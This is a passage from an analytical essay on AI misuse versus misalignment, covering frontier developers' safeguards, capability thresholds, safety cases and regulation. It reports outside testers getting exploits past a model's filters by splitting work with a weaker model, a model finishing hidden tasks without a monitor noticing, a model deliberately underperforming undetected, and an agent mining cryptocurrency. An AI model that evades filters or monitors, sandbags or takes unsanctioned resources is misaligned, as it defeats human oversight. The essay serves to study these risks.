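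Records of real work avoid some of the difficulty, since a real job gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But serious misconduct may be too rare to measure, and nobody has controlled the conditions to separate one cause from another. Someone also has to notice the misconduct. Alibaba's developers first learned about the mining from a firewall, not from any test of their agent.

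## Misuse and the rules built on the distinction

Tests of an assistant's inclinations mostly measure what it does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In misuse, the harmful aim comes from the person making the request, so the system's lack of harmful aims of its own offers little reassurance.

### When the owner supplies the aim

Most arguments about AI takeover, including Carlsmith's, concern systems that plan and that understand what they could do with more power. But a person could supply the planning and the understanding instead. The argument for catastrophe without agency goes like this:

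1. A catastrophe of this kind takes great ability, long-term planning and an understanding of how to gain and keep power.
2. People already plan and understand power, and some of them want a great deal of it.
3. An AI system therefore needs to supply only the ability.
4. A catastrophe could happen as soon as a sufficiently able system exists, even if no AI ever has aims of its own.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, is a precedent that did not involve AI. The worm had no aims, and its makers chose the target, gathered the intelligence and spent years planning.

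Suppose the lamp shop's assistant has run an honest business for a year, doing what its owner asks and keeping nothing for itself. The owner then sells the shop to a fraudster, who tells the assistant to stop buying lamps but keep taking orders. The sale doesn't change the assistant's abilities or inclinations. If it obeys, it will write the same friendly emails and collect payments just as efficiently. The assistant is now dangerous because it is obedient, which had made it a good manager for the previous owner, and the only inclination that could protect customers is a tendency to refuse.

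Developers want models to be faithful to human intent and concerned about harm. In October 2026 OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the new version is founded on faithfulness to human intent, and minimising harm is another of its five values. The fraudster's intent is clear, so an assistant that was only faithful would run the fake shop. In this case, concern about harm has to outweigh faithfulness.

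Any powerful tool is dangerous in the wrong hands, but a general-purpose system can help with many different crimes, and copying it costs almost nothing. A more serious objection to the argument is that a person can direct only so much. If each fake shop takes an hour of the fraudster's attention a day, he can run perhaps ten. An assistant that needs only the first instruction removes this limit, but then the AI is doing most of the planning, which step 3 leaves to people, and the danger grows with its ability to plan. Step 4 also does not specify how able a system has to be. A fake lamp shop is a long way from a catastrophe, and anyone attempting a catastrophe would have to avoid detection for much longer. The argument is right that an AI can do harm without any aspiration, but it gives little idea of how soon to expect a catastrophe.

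### Refusing and being unable

Refusals can hide a model's ability without removing it, so evaluators have to allow for them. For parts of its weapons testing, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of its model, without the usual safeguards, so that refusals would not lower the scores, but this version still occasionally refused.

A high refusal rate gives less protection against misuse when someone can keep asking. Suppose a model refuses 99% of requests for a fake invoice. If each request had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one invoice. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that has refused a request will probably refuse it again, but a determined person can also learn from each failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that a model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help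 in every one of a series of attacks.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can notice someone who repeatedly tries to misuse it and close the account. If the company publishes the model's weights, it loses that power, because anyone can run a copy privately and train it further, and the company cannot take back or repair the copies. Trained refusals still deter casual misuse but are weak protection against anyone with the skill and patience to retrain the model. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data lasts longer, but it would not prevent misuse that needs no such knowledge, such as setting up a fake lamp shop.

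Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy on severe risks, allows the company to weigh the benefits of releasing a model's weights against the risks. The company may also consider which models are already public, reasoning that one more adds little risk if others are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This is sensible for any single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, one careless release would make the next easier to justify.

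### One model with two names

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that at launch the vetted users were certain organisations in the United States.

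When someone asks Fable 5.1 for help with cybersecurity, the safeguards work in three stages:

1. A simple detector reads the model's internal activations and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate AI model examines the flagged conversation and, taking the detector's verdict into account, decides whether to block it.
3. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

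The third stage resembles inability more than refusal, because the user gets a model less able to help. Axios described the same arrangement for an earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests. The safeguards consistently detected the requests in Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, so the company concludes that Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than Opus 4.8 would.

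The underlying ability is still there. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits in 250 trials of a test based on flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 5, released in July, produced 131.

Anthropic can't be sure why someone made a request, so its safeguards rely on clues. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, the form programmers write, because a program's defenders usually have it. It isn't allowed to look for them in compiled programs, the form computers run, because attackers often have nothing else. The filter also blocks honest researchers who study compiled programs. Anthropic deliberately chose a wide safety margin. Fable 5.1 blocks less defensive programming than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 does.

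Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests trying to get complete exploits from Fable 5.1, but could not get one from it alone. In four sessions they got an exploit by using a second, weaker model for the critical steps. Fable 5.1 contributed work that seemed harmless, without being told the target or purpose. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1, so this may matter little in practice. But a filter that examines requests will always have trouble detecting a purpose the user doesn't reveal.

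Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use the product. This use of the model is close to Drexler's idea of giving a capable system a bounded task.

These arrangements control who can use an ability and for what. They do not protect against a trusted customer who turns dishonest, and anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model without Anthropic's filters. The filters also do not change how readily the model itself obeys. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse, and accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation, somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

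That readiness also depends on the model's instructions. In a test of single harmful requests, without the production filters, the model gave harmful responses 5.33% of the time when it had no standing instructions. With the instructions Anthropic uses on its own website, and the same weights, the rate was 0.47%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were responses that discouraged drug use but gave too much practical detail.

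Filters for biology and cybersecurity would not flag the fake lamp shop, because its assistant mostly answers emails and takes payments. The shop's customers depend on the model to detect the fraud and refuse to help, or on a bank or the police to stop it.

### Access to GPT-6 Astra

Also on September 1, OpenAI announced that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into exploits. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown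 flaws.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features at first. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Anthropic sends Fable 5.1's blocked requests to a weaker model. OpenAI's description of Astra puts more emphasis on training the model itself to refuse, with classifiers and monitoring as further layers. On a set of prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This makes the model's inclination depend on who is asking, so a criminal whose account OpenAI doesn't consider high-risk gets only the usual level of caution.

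OpenAI treats misuse and misalignment as separate ways Astra could cause harm. Limiting customers' access reduces only misuse. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company before any customer used it, so OpenAI also isolates its training systems and monitors the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of this monitoring at about 20%.

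OpenAI warns that its checks may also pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. An AI running a lamp shop could be interrupted this way. The company also has a commercial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

### Thresholds and the EU Code

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared features. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises to take extra precautions. Inclination plays a smaller part in these policies, and each company treats it differently.

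| Company | What a threshold measures | Where inclination counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether, for example, a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon | In a separate assessment of the risk from misalignment |
| OpenAI | Whether a model could strengthen existing routes to severe harm (High) or open new ones (Critical) | In alignment tests that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company |
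| Google DeepMind | Whether a model has the minimum abilities needed to cause severe harm by some foreseeable route | In judging the risk from misalignment |

Google DeepMind makes the most explicit use of the distinction. It accepts a model below every threshold, because such a model should lack the abilities needed for severe harm. Above a misuse threshold, the company has to show that its safeguards are good enough. For misalignment, it has set a lower, "tracked" level of ability, at which it may also accept a model that is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. The difference makes sense because a person who misuses a model supplies the propensity. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests still matters for misuse, because Google DeepMind counts safety training among its safeguards.

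The companies disagree about how to treat ordinary abilities such as persuasion. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that contains its thresholds. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. The score fell within the range for a higher risk level, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

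Resource acquisition is even less prominent in these rules. OpenAI lists autonomous replication and adaptation as a subject for further research, and Google DeepMind does not include the ability to get money or computing power among its four areas of risk.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats a system's capabilities, propensities and affordances (its tools and access) separately. For the shop's assistant, this means asking whether it could run a fake shop, whether it tends to do such things, and whether it has a bank card. Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the Code, among other rules. Google DeepMind considers the same three factors when it identifies risks, but it bases its thresholds on capability.

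Separating the three factors is useful because each calls for a different precaution. But a fraudster could buy the shop without changing any of them, so an evaluator also has to ask who will give the orders.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why the risk of using a system for a particular purpose is acceptably low. Google DeepMind requires one when a model reaches a critical threshold. A developer can argue that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried (inability), or that it could but won't (trustworthiness).

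An argument from inability has the great advantage of covering both misuse and misalignment. An assistant that cannot break into a bank cannot do so on its owner's instructions or on its own initiative.

The argument from inability becomes false as models improve. OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber ability in February 2026. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Less than four weeks later, it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The argument had already failed in August, because it requires good evidence that the ability is absent. Google DeepMind adds that outsiders may put far more effort into bringing out an ability than the developer put into testing for it. A developer therefore needs a margin for error, which shrinks with each better model.

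A developer can sometimes keep arguing that a model is safe because it lacks an ability by making the task harder. Anthropic argues that its models are safe partly because they are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. In the LinuxArena test, a model tries to complete a hidden task without a monitoring system detecting it. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded 15% of the time against the monitor then in use. Anthropic has since adopted a stronger monitor, and Mythos 5.1 succeeds against it 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. The company concludes that Mythos 5.1 is not significantly better at undermining today's oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight of its time. This reasoning is fair, but it depends on monitors continuing to improve as fast as the models they watch.

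An argument from trustworthiness could still hold after such improvement, but nobody yet has enough evidence to make a complete one. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It therefore depends heavily on isolating its models during research, and it now trains the most advanced ones without live internet access. In September it had added a warning to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

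Even a model that is perfectly loyal to its users could be misused, because a fraudster could trust it completely. For the public to trust it too, the developer would have to show that it refuses harmful orders, including skillfully disguised ones.

### Whether to regulate ability

One reason for laws to focus on ability is that trustworthiness is hard to prove. Evaluators can count working exploits, but tests of an AI system's values are much less stable. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) note in *Singapore Consensus* that simple design features can greatly change the results of such tests. Inclinations are also easier to change than abilities.

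In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes a broader case for limiting ability. He argues that many risks would remain even if developers could make AI reliably do what people want. For example, a few companies or governments might gain too much power, or many more people might become able to make terrible weapons. Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Because only a few companies make the specialised chips, he thinks governments could enforce the caps without knowing how any model tends to behave or what its owner intends. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence.

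Ability can be hard to measure. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can deliberately do badly on a test, when told to, without the company's monitors detecting it. Most tests of ability assume that the model is trying to do well. If it might not be, evaluators need to know something about its inclinations before they can trust the score.

The main argument against regulating ability is that the rules would also restrict useful systems. A cap low enough to prevent an AI from running a fake lamp shop would also prevent it from running a real one. Aguirre replies that people could still have powerful "Tool AI", which, like Drexler's bounded services, avoids combining the three properties. Such tools might still provide much of AI's benefit in medicine and science. But an assistant that manages a shop needs some of all three properties, so whether it remained legal would depend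 on where the limits were set.

It would be hard to justify giving up all such assistants to prevent small frauds, which banks and courts already deal with. The case for limiting ability is much stronger for designing biological weapons, because the possible harm is enormous and few people need the skill in their work. Cyber ability falls between the two, because an attack can do great damage but defenders need much the same skills to prevent one. Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by limiting who can use cyber ability.
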